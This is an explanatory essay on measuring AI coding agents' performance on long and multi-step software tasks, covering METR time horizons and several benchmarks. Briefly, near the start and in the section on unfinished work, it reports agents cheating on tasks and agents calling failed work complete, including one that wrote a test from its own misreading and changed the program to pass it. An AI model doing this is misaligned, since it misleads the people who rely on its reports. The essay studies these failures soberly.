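The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. METR looks for runs in which the agent passed by cheating and corrects their scores. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. METR set out the formula in a March 2026 review of its own statistics, and it can be rewritten as

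chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Statisticians call this logistic regression. On a chart where each doubling of human time takes up the same width, the result is an S-shaped curve that slopes downwards. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

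When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of β, and METR reports h as the time horizon. An h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduce METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. With those values, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task a tenth as long as its horizon (about 70 minutes) and a 20% chance of completing one ten times as long (120 hours). But METR had no 120-hour tasks, so the 20% figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve. For the same task, the half-life model gives 0.1%, and Hamilton's version of it gives 6%.

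A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence that an agent can keep track of dependent steps, at least within one session.

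### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the models, and METR added a warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR couldn't establish an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 even with its 38 hardest software tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks for their November 2026 results. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

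Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower than METR's figure. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they give only a rough check on the trend. Both doubling times are much shorter than the seven months METR reported in 2025.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against that conclusion. It found similar growth in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to tidy technical work with a clear definition of success.

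### When agents might finish a month's work

If the trend continues, the wait for any longer time horizon is

months from November 2026 = 3.6 × log₂(task length in hours / 27)

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, so agents would reach a one-month time horizon in early September 2027. They would reach a one-year horizon, or 2,000 hours, after 6.2 doublings, which takes about 22 months, around the end of September 2028.

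METR's time horizons, including the starting figure, could be off by a factor of 2.3, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). That would happen if METR's figures for how long tasks take people were all too high or all too low by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Because time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the dates by only about four months.

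| True time horizon in November 2026 | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours | 5 months | 18 months |
| 27 hours | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |

The growth rate matters more. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, agents would reach a one-month horizon in about 18 months and a one-year horizon in about 43 months, in mid-2030.

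ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by the same factor, it overestimates every model's time horizon by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same.

The past trend is fairly trustworthy, but it is little help in predicting how long the growth will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did, and has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first, and METR points out that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where it would level off.

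A one-month time horizon would also mean that agents fail at half of month-long tasks. With a β of 0.6, an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task when its 50% horizon is ten times the task's length. That takes another 3.3 doublings, so agents would reach 80% on month-long tasks a year later, in September 2028. METR found that using other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Together, the largest of those changes would cut the extra wait to about six months.

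### Guessed times and few long tasks

METR had little evidence about long tasks until recently. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None takes a person longer than 30 hours.

Because the collection has so few long tasks, a handful of them can change a strong model's result. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time after Opus 4.5 had failed every time.

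METR thinks the jump in scores on these public tasks is genuine, because the problems involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well. Contamination could also produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction.

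The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. For some tasks METR had both an early estimate and later timings, and it found that about 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. A task that METR lists as 20 hours could easily take 5 hours, or 80. Human times in the new collection are probably even less certain, because METR estimated most of them, as Faisal noted.

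Random errors in the time estimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but less so among the longest ones. A task can be among the longest listed only because somebody overestimated it, so the longest listed times are too long on average. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

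METR also tried counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. Recent models' time horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the long time horizons.

Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. If three engineers try a task and only the fastest finishes, the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical engineer. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

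Another bias could affect the doubling time itself. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. METR would then have underestimated the time horizons of the newest models, and the true growth would be faster than it reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Ten times longer may not be ten times harder

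METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this with item-response theory, a method examiners use for standardised tests. It uses candidates' right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. They treated 26 AI models as the candidates and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

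Difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for older models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their own estimates of the models' ability follow almost the same curve as METR's. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours.

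The extrapolation depends heavily on how much harder tasks become for agents as they get longer. If a 300-hour task is hardly more difficult than a 30-hour one, perhaps because the agent can divide it into parts, as Cotra expects of long projects, time horizons could jump from a week to several months with one new model. If long tasks instead become much harder because early mistakes affect all later work, time horizons could stall even if models keep improving at the usual pace. A smooth trend up to 27 hours is compatible with either possibility.

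Nguyen and Fithian also examined repeated attempts by a model at the same task. If each attempt is treated as independent, METR's curve predicts that all the attempts at a task will have the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. That fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always completed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others.

### When the engineer already knows the code

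The statistical corrections have a small effect compared with the choice of engineer. METR's testers are new to each task, and METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. In a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

If those ratios held for the new tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's work would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's. Agents would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to make up the difference. Their chance of completing a month of a maintainer's work would then reach 50% between May and December 2028, 8 to 15 months later than for a month of a contractor's work.

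The ratios probably exaggerate the gap on long tasks, because a contractor on a month-long job would get to know the program and could then work at nearly the maintainer's speed. Nobody has measured how quickly the gap closes, so the dates for maintainers are much less certain than those for contractors.

### Rebuilding whole programs in MirrorCode

Another way to study long tasks is to give agents a few very large ones and let them work for days. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, does this with 25 existing programs, including command-line utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for cryptography and compression. The agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on hidden tests, so the agent can't succeed by storing a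 list of right answers.

The best-known result involves gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The agents' best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

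At 40 hours a week, Epoch's estimate is 80 to 680 hours of human work. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, that work would cost $8,000 to $68,000, at least 30 times what the agent cost. But a company would also have to pay for the tests, which Epoch had already prepared. The estimate of human hours is also imprecise, since the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom.

METR's time horizons gave little reason to expect this result. Opus 4.6, the previous version of the model, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's curve, with a β of 0.6, would give it a 24% chance of completing an 80-hour task and an 8% chance of completing a 680-hour one. One success isn't enough to contradict those figures, especially since Epoch picked it as an example. But Cotra noticed that agents had also done better on the browser, the compiler and the ported game than a naive reading of their time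 horizons would suggest.

This is probably because the agent gets unusually good feedback when it rebuilds a program. It can find a mistake in one command before starting on the next.

Epoch also gives agents much larger budgets than most benchmarks do. Many benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. In MirrorCode, a single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human intervention. Epoch cites the run to illustrate its budgets. The run is evidence that an agent can keep working for that long, but its length doesn't indicate how good the resulting program was.

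Agents may score low on cheaper benchmarks partly because the spending limit stops them before they finish, just as a one-hour limit would keep an engineer from finishing a month-long project.

### Memory and current results in MirrorCode

All the evidence from MirrorCode is weaker because most of the 25 programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. An agent that remembered gotree's structure would have skipped many of the design decisions that make such a project slow for a person.

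Epoch screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch concludes that memorisation may have helped but did not dominate the results. A model could also have learned how programs of a certain kind usually work without memorising any particular one. A screen for memorised code might miss this kind of knowledge, which engineers also use.

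The current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. An agent has to write each one in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. The rarer language helps guard against memorization, because an agent that remembers the original code still has to translate it into a language it has seen less often. Each model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, for a total of 90 runs.

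Each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens, enough for 50,000 turns of the agentic loop if every request to the model held 200,000 tokens. This token budget is ten times what most of the programs had in Epoch's original experiments, but the new time limit would have stopped the 19-day run after seven days. Even with these budgets, agents have not fully solved MirrorCode.

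### Building from a standard

Agents can also build a program from a written specification. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 22 such tasks, such as writing programs that read web pages, unpack ZIP files or analyse C code. The agents received the official standards and a tenth of the tests, and were graded on hidden tests. Each program needed between 1,000 and 10,000 lines of code, which Zhang and colleagues estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months.

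Requiring MoonBit, a new programming language with little published code, reduced contamination. Models were certainly trained on programs that read ZIP files in other languages, but hardly any such programs existed in MoonBit.

GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks, up from 17 for its previous version, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15, up from 10. All four models solved the six easy tasks. The OpenAI models did much worse on the eight hard tasks, while the Anthropic models began to struggle on the medium ones. Because all four came out between November 2025 and early 2026, the rate of improvement is more informative than the scores.

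As their programs grew, the agents also spent more of their effort reading code they had already written, and Zhang and colleagues found that reading became a greater bottleneck than writing. This supports part of the doubters' argument, because an agent with a limited context window has to keep relearning how the program works. It also suggests that agents can relearn enough to finish programs of several thousand lines.

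But Zhang and colleagues had made some of the most important decisions in advance. They fixed the program's public functions, the types of data it used and the boundaries between its main parts, and the compiler rejected code that departed from them. An engineer starting with only the standard has to make these decisions too, and a poor one can make all the later work harder.

The agents could also submit a program, learn whether it had passed the hidden tests, and try again until it did. A failed result showed only that something was still wrong. That is less feedback than the agents in MirrorCode get from exact outputs, but more than an agent gets when its first submission is final.

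### Tasks without a simple pass mark

METR, MirrorCode and SWE-AGI mostly measure whether an agent completes a task. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that gives partial credit. The benchmark's September 2026 version has 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. One task is to rewrite Git, a program that stores versions of code, in the programming language Zig. Others include decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a model to forecast the weather.

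A partial score makes sense for tasks like these. A weather forecast, for example, can always be more accurate, so the work has no clear end. But partial scores make the results harder to compare with an engineer's, because an average of 50% could mean that an agent completed half the tasks perfectly or that it left every task half done. A half-finished version of Git would be little use to someone who needed a working one.

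The 20 hours in FrontierSWE are also the agent's working time, while METR's 27 hours are a person's working time. An agent that used all 20 hours might have done work that would take a person a week, or a month.

In FrontierSWE, every agent attempts each task five times, and the leaderboard gives the best and worst results as well as the average. This may be its most useful feature for judging long projects. Two agents could both average 60%, with one scoring between 55% and 65% and the other between 10% and 95%. A company might prefer the second agent if it could tell which attempt was best, but would be better off with the first if it had to use whatever it got.

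### One request and one final grade

In all these tests, the request stays the same until the agent finishes. This is true of the open-ended tasks too, since the measure of a good weather forecast doesn't change halfway through. In a month-long project at the online shop, the payment company might change its rules in the second week, and customers might reject the new checkout page in the third. The agent would then have to revise decisions that were reasonable when it made them.

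The agent's work also ends with one episode, even if that episode lasts 19 days. Within the episode, though, its earlier choices affect its later work. If it had chosen a bad way to store gotree's data in the first hour, it would have run into the consequences many times before it finished. Its success is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the doubters' claim, that mistakes will always accumulate until a large program stops working.

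The final grade depends on what the program does, so two versions of gotree with identical output get the same score, even if one has a clear design and the other repeats the same code in 40 commands. The difference would matter if a biologist later asked for a new option that had to work in all 40, but the benchmark doesn't test changes requested after the agent hands in its program.

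## Whether agents can keep building on their own code

Several benchmarks now include those later requests, and the agent has to start each request from the code it has already written. Agents usually fail at some point in the sequence, and researchers disagree about why. Some find that agents' code gets messier with almost every change. Others find that an agent does as well on its own code as on the developers' code, provided its own code still passes the earlier tests.

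### Chains of large requests

The most recent of these benchmarks, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), came out in November and has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for version 5.1 of the language Lua, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Each step starts from exactly the files the agent left after the previous one and has a limit of two to four hours. It also has its own hidden tests, most of which recheck earlier behaviour. Occasionally a step reverses an earlier requirement. For example, Lua 5.3 changed how numbers work, so the agent has to alter results that used to be correct.

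An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Nine models attempted each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of its steps but solving the task in only 18.5% of its runs. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Example | Runs solved by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a library | 18 | Making encryption routines faster without changing their output | 34.7% |
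| Moving to newer technology | 13 | Taking a web application from Rails 4.0 to Rails 8.1 | 19.2% |
| Adding features | 18 | Building a client for the Tor network over 12 releases | 12.5% |
| Following a standard through its versions | 20 | The Lua interpreter | 8.8% |

The pass marks are strict. In the speed tasks, the agent's code must run faster than a reference solution that Zeng and colleagues prepared. In 88.2% of the failed steps in these tasks, the code gave correct output but was too slow. In the other tasks, a step can have thousands of checks, and the program must pass all of them. A maintainer might accept some of these failed programs after a small correction.

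### From passed steps to solved tasks

A typical task has eight steps. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each one, it would pass all eight about 1% of the time (0.568⁸). Doubters calculate compounding errors this way, but the model's actual success rate was about 17 times as high.

One reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the steps in half of the tasks and 24% in the other half. It passes 57% of steps overall, but it solves 43% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or about 22% of all tasks. The repeated attempts suggest something like this happened. If Opus 5.5 had had an 18.5% chance on every task, four attempts would have produced at least one success on 56% of them. The actual figure was 31.9%, so the successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

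Steps within a task also tend to succeed or fail together. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. After a failure, an agent has to build on faulty code, and an old fault can be enough to fail the next step because most hidden tests recheck earlier behaviour. But the gap overstates how much harm a failed step does, because passed steps are also more common on easier tasks and with stronger models.

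A rough calculation shows that this dependence explains only part of the result. Agents passed about 41% of the steps in the first fifth of a task. If 41% of runs pass the first step, and 70.2% of the survivors pass each later one, then the share that completes eight steps is

0.41 × 0.702⁷ ≈ 3.4%

The nine models averaged 8.7%. If each step had passed independently at their overall rate of about 35%, the average would have been 0.02%. Differences between tasks and between models probably account for most of the gap.

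Many runs also failed too early for accumulated damage to be the main cause. On average, 54.7% of Opus 5.5's runs still had a perfect record during the first fifth of the steps, compared with 19.2% during the last fifth. When a task starts from nothing, the agent must build a complete working system in the first step. For a PHP interpreter, for example, the reference solution for that step has about 37,000 lines. Failing such a step is weak evidence of whether an agent can maintain its own code.

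In the longest example reported in detail, agents implemented 14 successive versions of the rules of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, one per step. Of 36 runs by the nine models, 15 passed the first step, 10 to 12 passed each step from the eighth to the eleventh, and only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three. Those last versions introduced difficult cryptography, so the decline reflects harder steps as well as mistakes carried over from earlier ones. Three runs passed all 14 steps, taking about seven hours each. In those runs the agent changed its own program 13 times and still passed the hidden tests after every change, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents always become unable to maintain a growing codebase.

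### Unfinished work that agents report as complete

Agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step ended with at least 77 minutes left. To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' final messages from a sample of 2,157 steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent said the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.

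These reports were poor evidence that the work was sound. When an agent reported that a step was complete and named no shortcomings, the step had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. Its steps failed 43% of the time overall and 26% of the time when it reported completion with no shortcomings, so a company that relied on those reports would still accept many faulty steps. The silent failure that Gorman described is therefore common on hard tasks, but these results don't show that agents usually hide failures on purpose.

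Agents typically stopped once their code passed all the sample tests they were given, or all the tests they had written themselves. In a web-page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every sample test but got the size of floating boxes wrong. Two of the sample tests covered floating boxes, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. In a mail-server task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments in a command for moving messages. It had the official standard in its files but misread the command, wrote a test based on that misreading, and then changed the program to pass the test.

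Successful runs of the same steps used an oracle more often than failed runs did. In a task about encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 assembled an independent set of conformance tests from software available on the machine and fixed the bugs they exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon compared its program with only one other implementation. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how many failures came from each cause.

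Agents also repeated mistakes from old code. While working on a tool for processing 3D scans, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that the program returned an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. The agent accepted the result because the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Horthy warned about this kind of copying, although here the agent copied a fault rather than just an awkward design.

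### Hard requests and inherited mistakes

Zeng and colleagues didn't run the later steps from correct code, so their results can't separate the difficulty of a request from the effect of earlier mistakes. Large requests are difficult even without earlier mistakes. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to complete 115 upgrades of open-source programs, each starting from a release that the project's developers had written. The median upgrade changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.1% of them in one attempt with a two-hour limit. It earned 69% of the available credit on average, so many of its failures were partial.

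Agents do considerably worse when they build on their own code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 pieces of work from the histories of seven projects. Agents scored over 80% when each piece started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they worked through a project continuously on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

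The score combines how much new behaviour works with how little old behaviour the agent has broken. In the continuous runs, the agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but they broke old behaviour faster than they repaired it. The best agent completed only 13% of the pieces without failing any test. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so the drop may be smaller now.

A drop of that kind may occur because the agent's code is so badly organised that the next change is harder to make, or because the code is organised well enough but contains unrepaired faults. A team would respond to the first problem by reviewing designs and refactoring, and to the second by running more tests.

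### How SlopCodeBench measures messy code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, studied the organisation of the code directly. They wrote 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

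Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function without any decisions has a complexity of one, and each "if" adds another route. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a weight, which they call its mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

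erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the online shop's login code has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions that each have 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The big function has a mass of 200, and the small ones have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%. Erosion rises if an agent adds the rule about new devices to the big function, and falls if it writes another small function for the rule.

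The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of needlessly wordy code.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard tool to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and handled seven options by hand, with nearly identical code for each.

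The share of programs that passed the tests of behaviour stated or shown in the instructions also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. No model completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every current and earlier test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and at only 28.1% even when Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests from earlier checkpoints. These tests include special cases that the agent has to work out for itself. Without runs that start from well-designed code, nobody can tell how much of the decline in success comes from messy code and how much from harder requests or old faults.

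Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, so people's code often deteriorates too, though more slowly. The comparison of speeds is rough because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a young program, while many of the projects were so large and mature that a single feature would hardly change their averages.

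Snorkel AI, which supports the project, publishes more recent results on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard page. GPT-6 Astra leads with 32 of the 196 checkpoints (16.3%), only three more than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.158 is below the average for the human projects, but its erosion is still high, at 0.559. The page gives only an average for each model, not the change from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' code still deteriorates as a program grows.

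The leaderboard also suggests that tidier code doesn't necessarily work better. When Opus 5.5 ran at very high effort instead of medium, its erosion fell from 0.700 to 0.495, but its share of fully correct checkpoints also fell slightly, from 14.3% to 12.8%. The cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17.

### The same task from two starting points

Researchers have to give an agent the same later task on two versions of a program to see whether agents' code makes later work harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), using a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode consists of three real changes in their original order. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once from code with the developers' earlier changes and once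 from code with its own. The request, model and hidden tests are the same both times.

Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when Pan and colleagues also required every earlier test to pass. On the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, and in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The disadvantage on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

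Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed any earlier tests when the new task began. The table shows the share of runs that ended with all new and earlier tests passing.

| Condition of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Starting from the developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
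| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests, new task still to do | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The disadvantage disappeared where the agents' code passed all earlier tests. The agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly inherited test failures rather than code that is harder to change.

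The design partly explains the 1.9%. An inherited test failure counts against the agent until it repairs the fault, but the agent never sees the test, starts each task in a new session, and isn't asked to fix anything. On a real team, somebody would probably see the failing test or hear a complaint. But the faults also hindered new work. Even when scored only on the new task, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often starting from code with inherited failures than from the developers' code.

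A library for reading lists of code changes shows how this happens. Pan and colleagues first had an agent add a function that reads such a list from a piece of text. The agent lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. They then asked it to let another part of the library accept text. The agent used a method that worked when it started from the developers' version of the code, but when it started from its own version, it reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

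"Inherited" failures often come from earlier tasks the agent never finished, rather than from working code it later broke. If an agent fails the first change, its code still fails earlier tests at the second. Claude Code, the best-known of the five systems, solved only about half of the first changes with either model. Preserving working code is therefore only part of the problem, and an agent would also pass on fewer failures if it solved more tasks correctly in the first place.

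### Whether messy code or failed tests do the damage

Agents' code deteriorates in SlopCodeBench, but in SWE-Maintain it makes no measurable difference to whether the next agent succeeds. Both results can be true because SlopCodeBench mostly describes what the code looks like, and a program can become uglier without becoming harder for an agent to change, at least for a while.

The detailed results of SlopCodeBench support this reading. Orlanski and colleagues measured how erosion at one checkpoint correlates with results at the next, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation with the next pass rate was −0.018, practically zero. The correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167, so more eroded programs were slightly more expensive to extend. The number of lines of code predicted both much better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502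 for cost.

SWE-Maintain reports similar results. Pan and colleagues measured six properties, including the size and complexity of the agent's earlier change. Where earlier tests passed, none of these properties reliably predicted that the change would hinder the next task. Simpler changes did seem to help in some cases where agents had failed when starting from the developers' code. On tasks that agents completed from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

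So in both benchmarks, messy code had little immediate effect on whether agents succeeded, but neither shows that this would still be true after dozens of changes. SWE-Maintain is especially weak on this point because its programs are small and its episodes short. Half of the programs have fewer than 1,744 lines, and the developers' typical change altered 17 lines, so two such changes would make up about 2% of a typical program. By the third task, the agent is still working mostly within a design that people made, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent wrote the entire program.

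Small programs are also easy for an agent to reread before each change, so a badly placed function causes little trouble. In a program of 170,000 lines, the agent would have to choose which files to read. Horthy's warning was about what happens after roughly twenty sessions, which an experiment with at most two earlier changes can't test.

The choice of models also limits the result, because Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rather than the strongest models available. In Multi-step SWE, a later version of the DeepSeek model passed 35.8% of steps, compared with 56.8% for Opus 5.5. A stronger model would probably leave fewer inherited test failures, but it might not leave a better design for the next task. Pan and colleagues also ran each task only once from each starting point, so their averages are more reliable than any individual case.

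One case shows that passing tests can hide a design problem. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks some names from Python 2. The library's developers had defined replacements once for the whole file. The agent corrected only the places that the task used, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the missing names. The agent's third task was to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, and 8 of 10 tests failed because of missing names that had nothing to do with the request.

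That is ordinary technical debt, and no test had revealed it. It appears to be uncommon over two or three small changes, because otherwise the average disadvantage would not have disappeared. Over so few changes, the evidence favours Pan and colleagues' explanation that unrepaired faults cause most of the harm. It is still unknown whether poor design harms agents' work later. Finding out would require much longer chains of changes, with the same tasks also run from well-kept code.

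### No engineers for comparison

None of these benchmarks reports how people perform on its tasks, although experienced engineers reviewed the tasks in Multi-step SWE and every step has a reference solution. An engineer might also miss one of several thousand hidden checks somewhere in a chain of eight steps. Opus 5.5's 18.5% therefore measures how far agents are from perfect work, and their distance from a skilled engineer could be larger or smaller.

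SWE-Maintain doesn't show how often a person would finish the task. Pan and colleagues kept only episodes in which the developers' changes passed all the relevant tests, and most of the tests came from those same developers, so the developers' success rate is 100% by construction. The developers could also discuss the request and correct a first attempt. The comparison shows how an agent performs when it starts from the developers' finished code.

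The 473 projects in SlopCodeBench show what ordinary human code looks like, but their programmers were solving different problems from the agents. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) is a published plan for a study comparing technical debt in agents' and people's code as projects develop, but it has no results yet.

### What the remedies gain and cost

If inherited test failures are the main problem, the obvious remedy is to run the earlier tests after every change and repair whatever fails. Pan and colleagues recommend this but didn't try it. It only works if the tests catch the fault, and the misread mail command shows why an agent's own tests may not. More testing isn't always better either. In SWE-Milestone, the best scores were associated with a moderate amount of testing and a lot of reading. GPT-5.2-Codex rarely ran tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them excessively, and both scored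 lower. This is only a correlation, and an agent may run more tests because it is already struggling.

Telling agents to write cleaner code makes their code cleaner but not more correct. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that lists bad habits to avoid and another that requires a plan before any code. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully correct checkpoints also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompts raised costs by about 12% on average across the three models tested. The code usually started out cleaner but deteriorated at much the same rate as code written without the prompts, although GPT-5.4's code improved over time with the list of bad habits.

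Better records help more. StateHarness, a system of notes and searches by Zou and colleagues, modestly raised the share of bugs fixed in chains of related bugs, but also led to more regressions. It reduced the number of unresolved problems, such as parts of the code that had become inconsistent with each other, from 60 to 43. In a separate test on chains of refactoring tasks, agents completed 35.3% of the chains instead of 29.4%, or one more chain in every 17. The share of follow-up checks they passed, such as whether they had updated the documentation, rose from 87.0% to 95.4%. On five long tasks in a command-line environment, the average score rose from 0.427 to 0.576.

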